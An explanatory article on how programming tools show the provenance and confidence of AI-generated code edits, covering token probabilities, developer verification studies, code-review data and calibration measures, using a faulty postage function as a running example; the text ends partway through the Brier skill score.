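# Provenance and confidence displays for AI-generated code edits

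## AI code edits, provenance and confidence: the basic ideas

Provenance and confidence displays are features of programming tools that help a person judge code an AI system has proposed. A provenance display shows where the code came from: which model produced it, in response to which request, and what anyone did to it afterwards. A confidence display shows the system's estimate of how likely the code is to be correct. Both are meant for a developer deciding whether to accept, check or reject a proposed change.

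An *AI edit* is a code change generated by an AI tool, whether it finishes one line or spans forty files. Developers accept many of them in a working day. Reading every one closely would use up much of the time the tool saves, but accepting them all unread lets mistakes into the program. A display is useful if it helps developers focus their attention on the mistakes.

### A ten-line example

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI tool for a function that works out postage. Express delivery costs 12. Standard delivery costs 5, and is free on orders of 50 or more. The tool proposes this:

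```
 1  def shipping_cost(items, express=False):
 2      """Standard postage is free on orders of 50 or more."""
 3      total = 0
 4      for item in items:
 5          total += item.price * item.quantity
 6      if express:
 7          return 12
 8      if total > 50:
 9          return 0
10      return 5
```

Line 8 is wrong. A standard order of exactly 50 should ship free, but the condition `total > 50` is true only for larger orders, so the shop charges that customer 5. The line needs `>=`. Mistakes like this at the edge of a range (boundary errors) are easy to miss. The code runs without an error message, reads naturally and gives the right answer for every other order.

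That is the plain version. A tool with an authorship label, the simplest provenance display, would put the same ten lines under a small badge:

```
[Written by AI]
 1  def shipping_cost(items, express=False):
    ...
```

A tool with a confidence display might leave out the badge and shade the line it is least sure of:

```
      7          return 12
▒▒▒▒  8      if total > 50:
      9          return 0
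```

The shading falls on the faulty line here only because the example puts it there. A real tool might shade line 1, or nothing.

### What the developer sees and can do

The smallest AI edits appear while the developer is typing. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, shows them at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text", which can be the rest of a line or a whole block. Tab accepts the suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line. The editor can also propose a follow-up change elsewhere in the file, with an arrow in the margin pointing to it.

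Larger edits come from agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, changing files and running commands as they go. The developer usually reviews this work as a *diff*, a view that compares the new version of a file with the old one. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* describes the usual colours, red for removed lines and green for added ones, and the buttons for keeping or undoing each change separately. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that edits awaiting review are already on the disk, so anyone who runs the program is running them. It also explains that the list of pending edits covers only changes the agent made with supported editing tools, so the developer has to find changes made through terminal commands some other way.

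An agent that runs on a remote server typically delivers its work as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared project, with a page where people discuss and approve it. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, a reviewer can ask the Copilot agent for changes in a comment or fix the code directly. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, approval from the developer Copilot asks for a review does not count, and someone else must also approve. By default, GitHub also does not run the project's automated workflows until a person allows it. Those workflows often include the tests, so the first person to read an agent's pull request may have no test results.

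### Tokens and their probabilities

The most obvious basis for a confidence display is the probabilities a language model already computes as it generates text. A model handles text as *tokens*, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a system that predicts the probability of a token given its context. To write code, the model uses the request and the code so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

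Suppose that after writing `if total` on line 8, the model gives `>=` a probability of 0.55, `>` a probability of 0.40, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The model will then sample the faulty `>` two times in five. When it does, that symbol has a token probability of 0.40, and a tool that shades low-probability tokens might well shade it.

Whether a tool can get token probabilities depends on the model's provider. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows how to request the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with the most likely alternatives at that position. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) compared the main proprietary model families and found that only the GPT models still return these values. Anthropic's Claude models never did, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tool built on Claude has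 to get its confidence values another way, for instance by asking the model to state a number.

A more basic problem is that a token probability measures how expected the token is at that point in the text, and correct code can be unexpected. The developer in the example never named the function, so the model could have called it `postage` or `delivery_fee` just as well as `shipping_cost`. The probability is split among several good names, so each one gets a low value. In an example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting by token probability marked a function's name, while the actual mistake was a `1` that should have been `-1`.

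Code can also be wrong when the model gives it a high probability. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) quotes a buggy line from GPT-3.5 whose tokens had an average probability of 91%. Across thousands of line completions, only 52% of those averaging above 90% passed their tests. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the underlying problem remains. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that the same model wrote for one task. One compares every pair of elements in a list, as the task requires, and the other compares only neighbours and fails. Their average token probabilities are about the same. This can happen because the model assigns probabilities one token at a time, while correctness depends on what the finished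 program does when it runs. The study used small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that explanation does not depend on size.

### Two different questions

*Provenance* is the record of who or what wrote a piece of code, with which model, from which prompt, and what has happened to it since. The simplest form is an authorship label. GitHub keeps a fuller record for its Copilot coding agent. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit (a saved set of changes) names Copilot as author and the person who set the task as co-author, and links to a session log that covers the agent's reasoning and the tools it used to make and check its changes.

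A *confidence value* is a number between 0 and 1 that a system attaches to an edit, or to part of one, as its estimate of how likely a stated outcome is. The outcome has to be stated because an edit can be "right" in several senses. The postage function might have a 0.9 chance of passing the project's existing tests, if none of them covers an order of exactly 50, and a much lower chance of doing what the shop wants. A token probability becomes a confidence value only when somebody offers it as an estimate of such an outcome. The estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the values match how often the outcome occurs.

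Provenance records and confidence values can be wrong in different ways. A provenance record is a claim about the past that is either true or false. If a badge reads "Written by AI" but a colleague typed the function by hand, the badge is wrong. A confidence value of 0.7 on a faulty edit need not be wrong, because about three in ten edits with that value should be faulty. Checking whether confidence values are accurate requires a large batch of edits.

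Provenance is only indirect evidence of correctness. A developer who knows that a certain model often makes mistakes on boundary conditions can check every comparison carefully when the badge names that model. But the badge doesn't supply that knowledge. It also applies equally to all ten lines, and would be the same if line 8 were correct. Shading can single out line 8, but it doesn't show who asked for the function or what they asked for, which a colleague will want to know if a customer complains six months later.

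### Trust, reliance and checking

People who build these displays often say they want to increase trust. That goal is unclear, partly because software researchers have used the word loosely. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2026), in *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development* (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*), examined 2,670 papers from leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024. Trust appeared in the title or abstract of 58. Three of those defined it, and one used an established model of trust. Elsewhere in the field, they found studies that treated trust as the rate at which developers accept AI suggestions.

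Psychologists and philosophers treat trust as an attitude. Here, *trust* means a user's belief that the tool or its output will do what is needed, and researchers measure it by asking users. *Reliance* is what the user does with the output, such as accepting it unchanged, and researchers measure it by observing users. Either can occur without the other. A developer with a deadline in an hour may accept code without trusting it. Baltes and colleagues also describe developers who accept AI code because they trust the later tests and reviews. Conversely, a developer interviewed for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trusted the tool while expecting that its code might not even compile, because the code was easy to fix afterwards.

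*Verification* is whatever the user does to find out whether an edit is right: reading, running, testing, searching or rewriting. It is separate from trust. In the survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI code, and 44.5% said they mostly or completely trust it unmodified. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them trust the code but still check it.

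A developer can also check code without finding the error. If they test the postage function on orders of 20 and 80, both answers are correct, because the fault appears only when an order is exactly 50. A study that counts how often people run the code would record that this developer checked it, but not that they missed the fault.

What matters in the end is the decision, and for a simple choice between accepting and rejecting there are four outcomes:

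| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Edit is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Accepting the postage function as it stands is over-reliance. Rejecting it is correct, even for a bad reason such as disliking the variable names. The table records whether a decision was correct, but it cannot show whether the person told good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, discusses this weakness. In most of the experiments, participants first answer alone and then revise after seeing the advice. That is awkward to copy in programming, where the tool is meant to save the developer from writing a version first. The table also needs a fixed unit. A developer who repairs the eighth line of a ten-line function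 and keeps the rest has rejected the edit if the unit is the whole function, but has made ten correct decisions if the unit is the line.

The table helps show why a rise in trust can be good or bad. Suppose a tool produces 100 edits, of which 80 are right, and a wary developer accepts 60% of them without being able to tell which are right. The program then gets 48 right edits and 12 wrong ones. If a friendlier display raises the developer's trust, and acceptance rises to 90% for right and wrong edits alike, the program gets 72 right edits and 18 wrong ones. Under-reliance has fallen by 24 edits and over-reliance has risen by 6, which is a net benefit unless a wrong edit does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. If only 30 of the 100 edits are right, the same rise in acceptance adds 9 right edits and 21 wrong ones. In both cases the developer is no better at telling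 right edits from wrong ones, an ability called sensitivity that has to be measured separately. A questionnaire would show the same increase in trust for both tools.

Trust is best judged by whether it fits the tool. Baltes and colleagues take two terms from philosophy to describe this. Trust is *well-grounded* when it matches how reliable the thing actually is, and *justified* when it rests on good evidence, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who relies on a performance report that turns out to be forged has trust that is justified but not well-grounded. Much the same is true of a developer who leaves line 8 alone because a normally dependable display did not shade it.

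## How developers check AI edits when the tool shows neither

Developers check AI edits much as they check any other code, and a display is worth adding only if it improves on those checks. The table lists the main checks and applies them to the faulty postage function, which charges postage on a standard order of exactly 50 when it should ship free.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
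|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | A missing requirement, a wrong name, an odd design | Mistakes that look natural, such as `>` for `>=` |
| Running it | Crashes, missing packages, wrong answers on the inputs tried | Everything else (orders of 20 and 80 both come out right) |
| Automated tests | The same, and again after every later change | Cases nobody wrote a test for, and tests that expect the wrong answer |
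| Tracing critical cases by hand | Boundary errors, if the developer thinks of an order of exactly 50 | Cases that don't come to mind |
| Rewriting part of it | Any difference between the two versions | A misreading of the postage rule that both versions share |

Tests written by the AI tool need extra care because a model that has misread the postage rule may also write a test that expects an order of 50 to cost 5, and the faulty function will pass it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) suggests sorting checks by where their evidence comes from. Running the code, looking at the output and asking the same AI to explain itself all use evidence from the exchange between user and tool. A hand calculation, an older implementation or a colleague's review adds evidence that is at least partly independent.

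### Which checks people report

Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding tools, most of them software engineers (*Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 2026). Given a list of checks, 73.3% said they run the code and look at the output, 66.4% trace its logic, 26.7% use unit tests (automated tests of small pieces of code) and 20.7% ask for a colleague's review. Only 25.0% read every line before running the code, while 44.8% read it but expect to miss subtle errors and 30.2% skim it or run it straight away. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

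Respondents who read more carefully reported accepting such bugs less often (a rank correlation of −0.53). But each respondent gave both answers, so the correlation may partly reflect a generally careful temperament. About one in ten respondents with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with half of those with eight years or more.

O'Brien and colleagues studied researchers who write code for their own science, mostly at American universities. They asked each one to describe a recent task and how they judged the result, and analysed 506 of these accounts. Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8% of accounts, inspecting its output in 22.5%, reading the code in 19.4%, using a test suite in 2.8% and having a colleague review it in 2.0%. These figures are lower than in the Bangladesh study partly because of the method, since people tick more items on a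 list than they mention unprompted. They also date from July and August 2025, when most of these researchers were using chatbots rather than agents that run and test code themselves.

Some of these light checks are adequate. If the edit changes the colours of a chart, looking at the chart is enough. If it fixes a bug, a clean run shows only that the original error message has gone, and the fix may have broken something else. Yet in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, the only check mentioned was running the code. One researcher did a better check with little effort by making two small data files with an obvious right answer and running the code on them.

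The researchers also rated how confident they were in their own evaluation of the output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between that confidence and which checks people reported, or how many. People described their checks in short written accounts, a coarse measure that could miss a real link. But confidence in the evaluation rose with confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and with confidence in doing the task unaided (r = 0.30), so some people may feel they have checked an edit well mainly because they trust the tool.

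### Stricter standards for AI pull requests

Neither survey compared AI code with a colleague's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) made that comparison by asking 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human and AI pull requests. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests. Before looking closely, 64.9% trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI ones more. Most (61.1%) wanted more evidence before approving an AI pull request.

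The answers differed most on what to do about leftover doubt and on what evidence is enough:

| Share of respondents who | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval when part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Approve mainly once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
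| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Simulate the code in their head | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Rewrite part of the logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |

Respondents use tests more on AI code but are less willing to approve it on the basis of tests. These answers are consistent, since a test can help someone investigate a change without proving it right. Two other answers are harder to reconcile. The share of respondents whose standard for approval is reasoning through critical cases almost doubles for AI code, but the share who simulate the code mentally, an obvious way to do that reasoning, falls by ten points. Reviewers may reason while running the code, or they may not always apply the standard they state. They use about three checks for either kind of pull request.

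Respondents reported their own behaviour, and the survey's design may have encouraged them to report a difference. They answered questions about human and AI work side by side, and one question was about what makes AI pull requests harder to approve. They also had to decide for themselves which pull requests counted as AI-authored. Still, they could answer "about the same" to the question about evidence, and only 27.6% did.

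### How well people judge without help

Many reviewers rely on their own reasoning, and the best evidence of how good that reasoning is comes from an experiment on assertions. An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if a given condition is false. One for the postage function might check that postage is 0 for a standard order of 50 or more. Some researchers hope that developers will be able to review short AI-written assertions instead of whole programs.

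Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Every function came with an AI-written assertion about its result, and the programmers had to decide whether the assertion was correct. About half of the assertions were correct. Participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones. Overall, they were right only about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

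The gap was widest for a function that returns the sorted, distinct elements that two lists share. The wrong assertion rebuilt this result from the first list but kept that list's duplicates. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

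Participants who caught a wrong assertion took 123.0 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97.1. Some of the extra time may have gone to confirming a fault they already suspected, so the difference doesn't show that checking for longer would catch more errors. Kaufman and colleagues also had ten other developers think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where these developers judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that broke it. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Developers only occasionally tried to break an assertion that looked right to them.

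Developers often became suspicious of an assertion by comparing it with the function's description, clause by clause. This works well when a requirement is missing altogether, and one developer quickly noticed that an assertion had dropped the condition that all inputs be integers. It should work less well on a fault like the one in line 8 of the postage function, because the description and the code both mention free postage and the number 50. Intuition did worse, and 7 of the 12 judgements that drew on it were wrong.

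Explanations did not help overall. Some assertions had no comment, and others had a plain-English comment that was exact, too strict, too loose or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would improve accuracy, but even exact ones made no significant difference, though participants spent about 20 seconds longer on those items. Loose comments may have done harm. A loose comment omits a condition in the assertion, such as that the result has no duplicates, so nothing in it is false and the gap is easy to overlook. Accuracy was 62.7% with no comment and 54.3% with a loose one, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The rise in confidence is the firmer result, because the drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact comments, and only narrowly (p = 0.037).

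Programming experience did not predict accuracy either. The experienced developers in the Bangladeshi survey reported reading much more carefully, but this experiment gives no sign that experienced developers catch more errors. Most of its participants had ten years of experience or less, so it is a weak test of the most senior developers.

The assertions came from older OpenAI models, which matters little for a study of what people notice. The size of the functions and the error rate matter more. The functions were only a few lines long, and larger edits are probably harder to judge. Half of the assertions were wrong, so the experiment cannot show how closely people look when errors are rare.

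### What observation adds

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, gave 76 developers, mostly students, 25 minutes for a programming task. Each developer then watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing in each interval. The share of intervals spent reading was 14.6 percentage points lower in the group with AI tools than in the group without, and the share spent running code was 9.6 points higher. These differences may not be due to the tools alone, because the group without AI tools consisted of people who rarely or never used them. Still, they are consistent with the survey answers about running more tests and simulating less code.

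The AI tools helped, and all ten participants who got every part of their task right had used them. But developers often finished a step without doing it correctly. In the second step of the Java task, 25 of the 31 developers with AI tools finished, and only 8 had a correct result.

Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small application with their own tools. Three read every generated file before running anything, a share close to the quarter of survey respondents who said they read every line. Others judged the code by the page it produced, without reading it, and one of them could not find a small bug in the finished program. Developers also described faults that a working demonstration had not revealed. In one case the server and the web page no longer used the same format for the data they exchanged, and in another a fix had silently switched off the checks on user input.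 One developer accepted code despite having doubts about it, because rejecting it would have wasted the tokens already paid for.

Much more data is available on code review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. People were reviewing an agent's code in only 6,519 of them. Those conversations had 11.8% more rounds than the ones in which people reviewed human code. Some of the extra rounds came from managing the agent rather than from closer scrutiny of its code. In one exchange of 16 turns, the agent offered to open a separate pull request and later said that it could not.

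Zhong and colleagues also report that 17.5% of the conversations about agent code ended in a related code change after the reviewer's first round, compared with 47.6% for human code. The gap is largely because two thirds of the conversations about agent code continued past that round, while almost all of those about human code had finished. Among the conversations that ended there, about half in each group led to a change.

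A clearer difference is that reviewers asked agents fewer questions. Reviewers were trying to understand the change in 17% of their opening comments on agent code, compared with 31% on human code. This fits the drop in requests for clarification that Rahman and colleagues found in their survey.

Review records contain only what reviewers wrote, so they leave out code reading that led to no comment and bugs that nobody noticed. Zhong and colleagues also classified code by the account that submitted it, so they counted AI code that a person submitted under their own name as human-written.

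Reviewers say they apply stricter standards, but there is less evidence of this in their behaviour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, cites a study of code repositories by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI pull requests received no review and that the people who did take part were often steering the agent rather than independently inspecting its code. A reviewer who intends to block doubtful changes can still approve a faulty one that raises no doubt. The developers who said in the technical debt survey that they verify AI code could mean anything from reading every line to running it once.

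### What a display would have to supply

In the assertion experiment, programmers without help caught about half of the wrong items and rejected about a quarter of the right ones, which gives a rough baseline. A useful display would help them catch more wrong items without rejecting more right ones. A general warning that AI code may contain mistakes is unlikely to do that, because it applies equally to right and wrong edits. Many reviewers are also already wary of AI code.

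Developers seem to lack a reason to doubt a particular line that looks fine. Once they have one, they are quite willing to work through an example. A mark on line 8 of the postage function would give them that reason, and a suggestion to try an order of exactly 50 would bring them close to finding the fault. The mark has to be based on something other than how natural the code looks, because developers can already see that and it misleads them. It also has to be quick to act on, because people under time pressure fall back on running the code. A record of which checks someone has already done could save some of the effort of checking.

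Reviewers also ask for information that a confidence value does not contain. Rahman and colleagues asked what they would most like to see before starting a review. For AI pull requests, 35.6% chose a summary of which parts were AI-generated and which a person had edited, compared with 11.7% for human pull requests. A statement from someone who can explain and maintain the change was chosen by 33.9%, compared with 16.3% for human pull requests. These requests for provenance concern responsibility at least as much as correctness. Users' own impressions cannot establish whether such information would help anyone find a fault, because participants in the assertion experiment felt as sure of their wrong judgements as of their right ones.

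## Computing a confidence value and checking its calibration

To shade line 8 of the postage function, a tool needs a number for each line. Its makers have to decide what the number predicts, find a way to compute it, and compare it with the outcomes of a large batch of edits.

### Choosing the outcome

The faulty postage function fares differently on five outcomes that a tool might predict:

| Outcome | Result for the postage function |
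|---|---|
| Passes tests on orders of 20 and 80 | Yes |
| Passes a test on an order of exactly 50 | No |
| The developer accepts it | Yes, if the developer misses the fault |
| Share of its text that survives the later fix | Over 99% |
| Has no security hole | Yes |

A confidence value of 0.95 would be a sensible forecast of how much text survives, but it would be badly wrong as a forecast of the test at exactly 50.

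Real edits show similar gaps. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models fix 1,041 security problems flagged by a code scanner. With one model, Qwen2.5-72B, 70.2% of the fixes cleared the warning without triggering another, but only 16.0% brought the code closer to the developer's own fix, and 3.7% matched that fix exactly. If a tool gave all these fixes a confidence of 0.7, that would be about right for the first outcome but far too high for the other two.

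Spiess and colleagues prefer to judge code by whether it passes tests, because tests run automatically and accept correct code however it is written. But tests can be incomplete, and they can fail good code. About 7% of completions that exactly reproduced a project's original line failed a test, because the tests were "flaky", meaning their results depended on things like network conditions or the order in which they ran.

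Acceptance is much easier to record, since the editor registers every suggestion a developer takes or dismisses. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) uses six months of logs covering 24.8 million suggestions, of which developers accepted 26%. But developers may dismiss correct code because they already know what they want to type. They may also accept wrong code, as programmers in the assertion experiment did with half of the wrong assertions. A tool that learns to predict acceptance will therefore give high values to the mistakes developers tend to miss, so acceptance is a poor choice for a display meant to catch those mistakes.

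Survival has a similar weakness. Koohestani and colleagues measure it by counting the single-character changes between the suggestion and the final code, dividing by the length of the longer text, and subtracting the result from 1. Repairing the postage function requires adding one character to about 265, so the faulty version scores 0.996.

Security needs its own labels because insecure code often passes its tests. A function that pastes whatever a customer types into a database query works for ordinary customers, but an attacker can use it to read other people's orders. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) uses 27,318 C functions labeled "vulnerable" or "clean". For ordinary defects, it uses a different collection with separate labels for wrong output, timeouts and crashes.

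Checking the calibration of a display that shades lines also requires knowing whether each line is right or wrong, but a failed test only shows that something in the program is wrong. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) give failed programs and their test results to stronger models and ask for the smallest repair that passes. Every token the repair changes counts as wrong, and so does any line that contains one. In the postage function, only line 8 would count as wrong. The labels are approximate because a smaller repair might exist.

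### Combining token probabilities

The cheapest estimate uses the token probabilities that the model computed while writing the edit. The tool needs a provider that returns them, but there is almost no extra cost. It then has to turn many probabilities into one number. Spiess and colleagues take the ordinary average, while Koohestani and colleagues take the geometric mean, which multiplies the *k* probabilities together and takes the *k*-th root:

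```
confidence = (p1 × p2 × ... × pk)^(1/k)
```

Here are four ways of combining the probabilities, applied to a short edit and a long one that each contain a single doubtful token:

| | Four tokens: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | Forty tokens: 39 at 0.99, one at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both averages hide the token at 0.2 in the long edit, and a developer who sees 0.95 has little reason to look for it. Code changes often consist mostly of high-probability tokens with a few very low-probability ones, since much of the text is routine. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in all 14 models they tested.

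The product keeps the weak spot visible but falls as the edit gets longer. Forty tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.13, so an edit with no particular weak spot looks as bad as the one in the table. The minimum avoids both problems, and it was the best basis for a calibrated value in the tests by Lin and colleagues. But one harmless choice, such as a function's name, can determine the result.

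Lin and colleagues tried two alternatives to the minimum token probability, which a single unusual name can lower. One averages a few of the lowest probabilities, and the other gives more weight to doubtful tokens that strongly influence later tokens. Neither beat the plain minimum overall. For a display that shades lines, Gros and Devanbu take the minimum within each line, so an unusual name at least affects only the lines where it appears.

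### Asking the model

A tool can show any model its finished edit and ask for the probability that the edit is correct. If token probabilities are available, the tool can instead ask whether the edit is correct and use the probability of the answer "True". Some of the probability may go to words other than "True" and "False", so Spiess and colleagues also divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of the two answers. If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the confidence value is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

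Gros and Devanbu prompt a model to list one confidence value per line of code. GPT-4o's replies averaged 432 tokens because the prompt let it reason first, and about 4% of its lists were unusable. The extra call costs money and can start only when the edit is complete. They suggest showing the code immediately and adding the confidence marks a little later.

For larger edits, the judge can be an agent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a second agent, built on the same model as the first, read-only access to the project. They asked it for a probability of success before the work began, at three points during the work, and at the end. An estimate made before the work begins can help a developer decide whether to delegate the task, but it cannot identify a faulty line.

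The wording of the prompt also affects the estimate. A plain review of a finished edit cost $0.23, and a review that told the agent to hunt for bugs first cost $0.52. In one case, the plain review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a search. The bug-hunting review found that another part of the program would drop the field, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. But a more sceptical prompt can also lower the estimates for all edits. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered them by an average of 0.11 for edits that worked and 0.12 for edits that failed, so the extra spending did almost nothing to help distinguish the two groups.

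### Agreement among repeated samples

Because the model picks tokens partly at random, the same request can produce a different program each time. Agreement between the programs suggests that the model puts most of its probability on one answer.

The simplest method compares text. Gros and Devanbu generate five extra versions of an edit and check which tokens of the original reappear. A token that appears in three of the five gets a confidence of 0.6, and a line gets the average confidence of its tokens. This method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but it counts harmless differences as disagreement. If one version uses the name `subtotal` instead of `total` for the running total, every line that mentions `total` gets a lower confidence.

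Running the programs avoids that problem. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a method in which the model also writes test inputs, without the expected answers. The tool runs every program on these inputs in a sandbox (an environment closed off from real data) and groups the programs whose outputs all match. The confidence value is the share of programs in the largest group. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) forms groups in the same way but also counts a crash as an output, labelled by type of error.

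Suppose the model writes the postage function ten times, six times with `>=` and four times with `>`. If one of the inputs is a standard order of exactly 50, the programs split six to four, so the correct version gets a confidence of 0.6 and the faulty one could get 0.4. If the only inputs are orders of 20 and 80, all ten programs agree and the confidence is 1.0. Like manual testing, the method can only find differences that its inputs expose.

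Another option is to search for an input on which two programs differ. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) tested this with five programs per problem and a limit of ten seconds per pair. Five programs make ten pairs, so comparing them all can take up to 100 seconds of computing, which is too slow for suggestions that appear as the developer types. If the search finds no difference within the limit, the two programs count as equivalent, so programs that are hard to analyse may get more confidence than they deserve.

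No form of agreement helps when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it always reads "50 or more" as "more than 50", all ten programs are wrong and the confidence is still 1.0. The functional clustering method's few confident errors all came from misread prompts. Cost is also a problem for bigger edits. Some of the agent tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used took around 15 minutes, and each extra sample costs about as much as the original, so generating five extra versions would make the total cost about six times as high.

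### Training a separate predictor

A tool can also learn from examples of good and bad code. Vasconcelos and colleagues built a small *edit model*, which predicts the tokens that people will change. They asked nine programmers to make AI completions correct and gave them tests to check their work. Six programmers worked on each completion, and a token's score was the fraction of those six who edited it. If five of the six had changed the `>` in line 8, it would have scored 0.83.

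This was closer to a lookup table than a general model, because it covered only the completions those programmers had corrected. That was enough for an experiment on highlighting, but a real tool would need to learn from large logs of developers' edits. Once trained, it would take little compute to run. Like acceptance data, its labels would miss mistakes that developers hadn't noticed. The nine programmers had tests to alert them to mistakes, but most developers in the logs would not.

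A *probe* looks inside the model instead. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, at each layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) defines a linear probe as a simple classifier trained on these states to predict some property, in this case whether the code is correct. The study found some signal of correctness even in the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, which suggests that a probe partly picks up how hard the task is.

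In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to build a probe. They feed the model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks, then subtract the average hidden state of the incorrect programs from that of the correct ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new program scores higher the further its hidden state lies along that direction. The score can rank programs, but it has to be rescaled to give a probability.

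The programs in a pair may also differ in ways unrelated to correctness, such as variable names or the use of a loop, and the direction can reflect these differences too. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove these differences by using pairs that differed only in the fault, for instance with `==` changed to `!=`, but this did not improve the results. They also varied how they extracted the direction, and no single set-up worked best across models and collections of tasks.

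Probes need access to hidden states, which the makers of closed models don't normally provide. Gros and Devanbu get around this by having a small open model read the finished code and applying the probe to that model's hidden states. The small model has only 0.5 billion parameters, so it can run on the developer's own machine. Collecting labelled code takes the most effort. They used roughly a thousand programs, with a label for every token, and argue that a large company could pay experts to label that many by hand. A more complicated probe may not be worth the extra effort. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found no consistent gain from following the hidden states across many tokens instead of reading them at one.

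### Measuring calibration

Suppose a tool gives 100 edits a confidence of 0.9, and 70 of them turn out to be right. It gives another 100 edits a confidence of 0.5, and 50 of those turn out to be right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and outcomes. To compute it, researchers sort the edits into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of edits that were right, and they weight each gap by the number of edits in the bin:

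```
ECE = sum over bins of (edits in bin / all edits) × |share right − average confidence|
```

In the example, the gap is 0.2 for the first hundred edits and 0 for the second hundred, so the ECE is half of 0.2, or 0.10.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence value and the outcome, which is 1 for a right edit and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In the first hundred edits, each of the 70 right edits adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. Every edit at 0.5 adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong, so the Brier score for all 200 edits is also 0.25.

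That number means little by itself, because a low score is easier to get when nearly all edits are right or nearly all are wrong. The *Brier skill score* compares it with the score of a lazy forecaster who always gives the base rate, meaning the overall share of right edits:

```
skill = (Brier score of base rate − Brier score of tool) / Brier score of base rate
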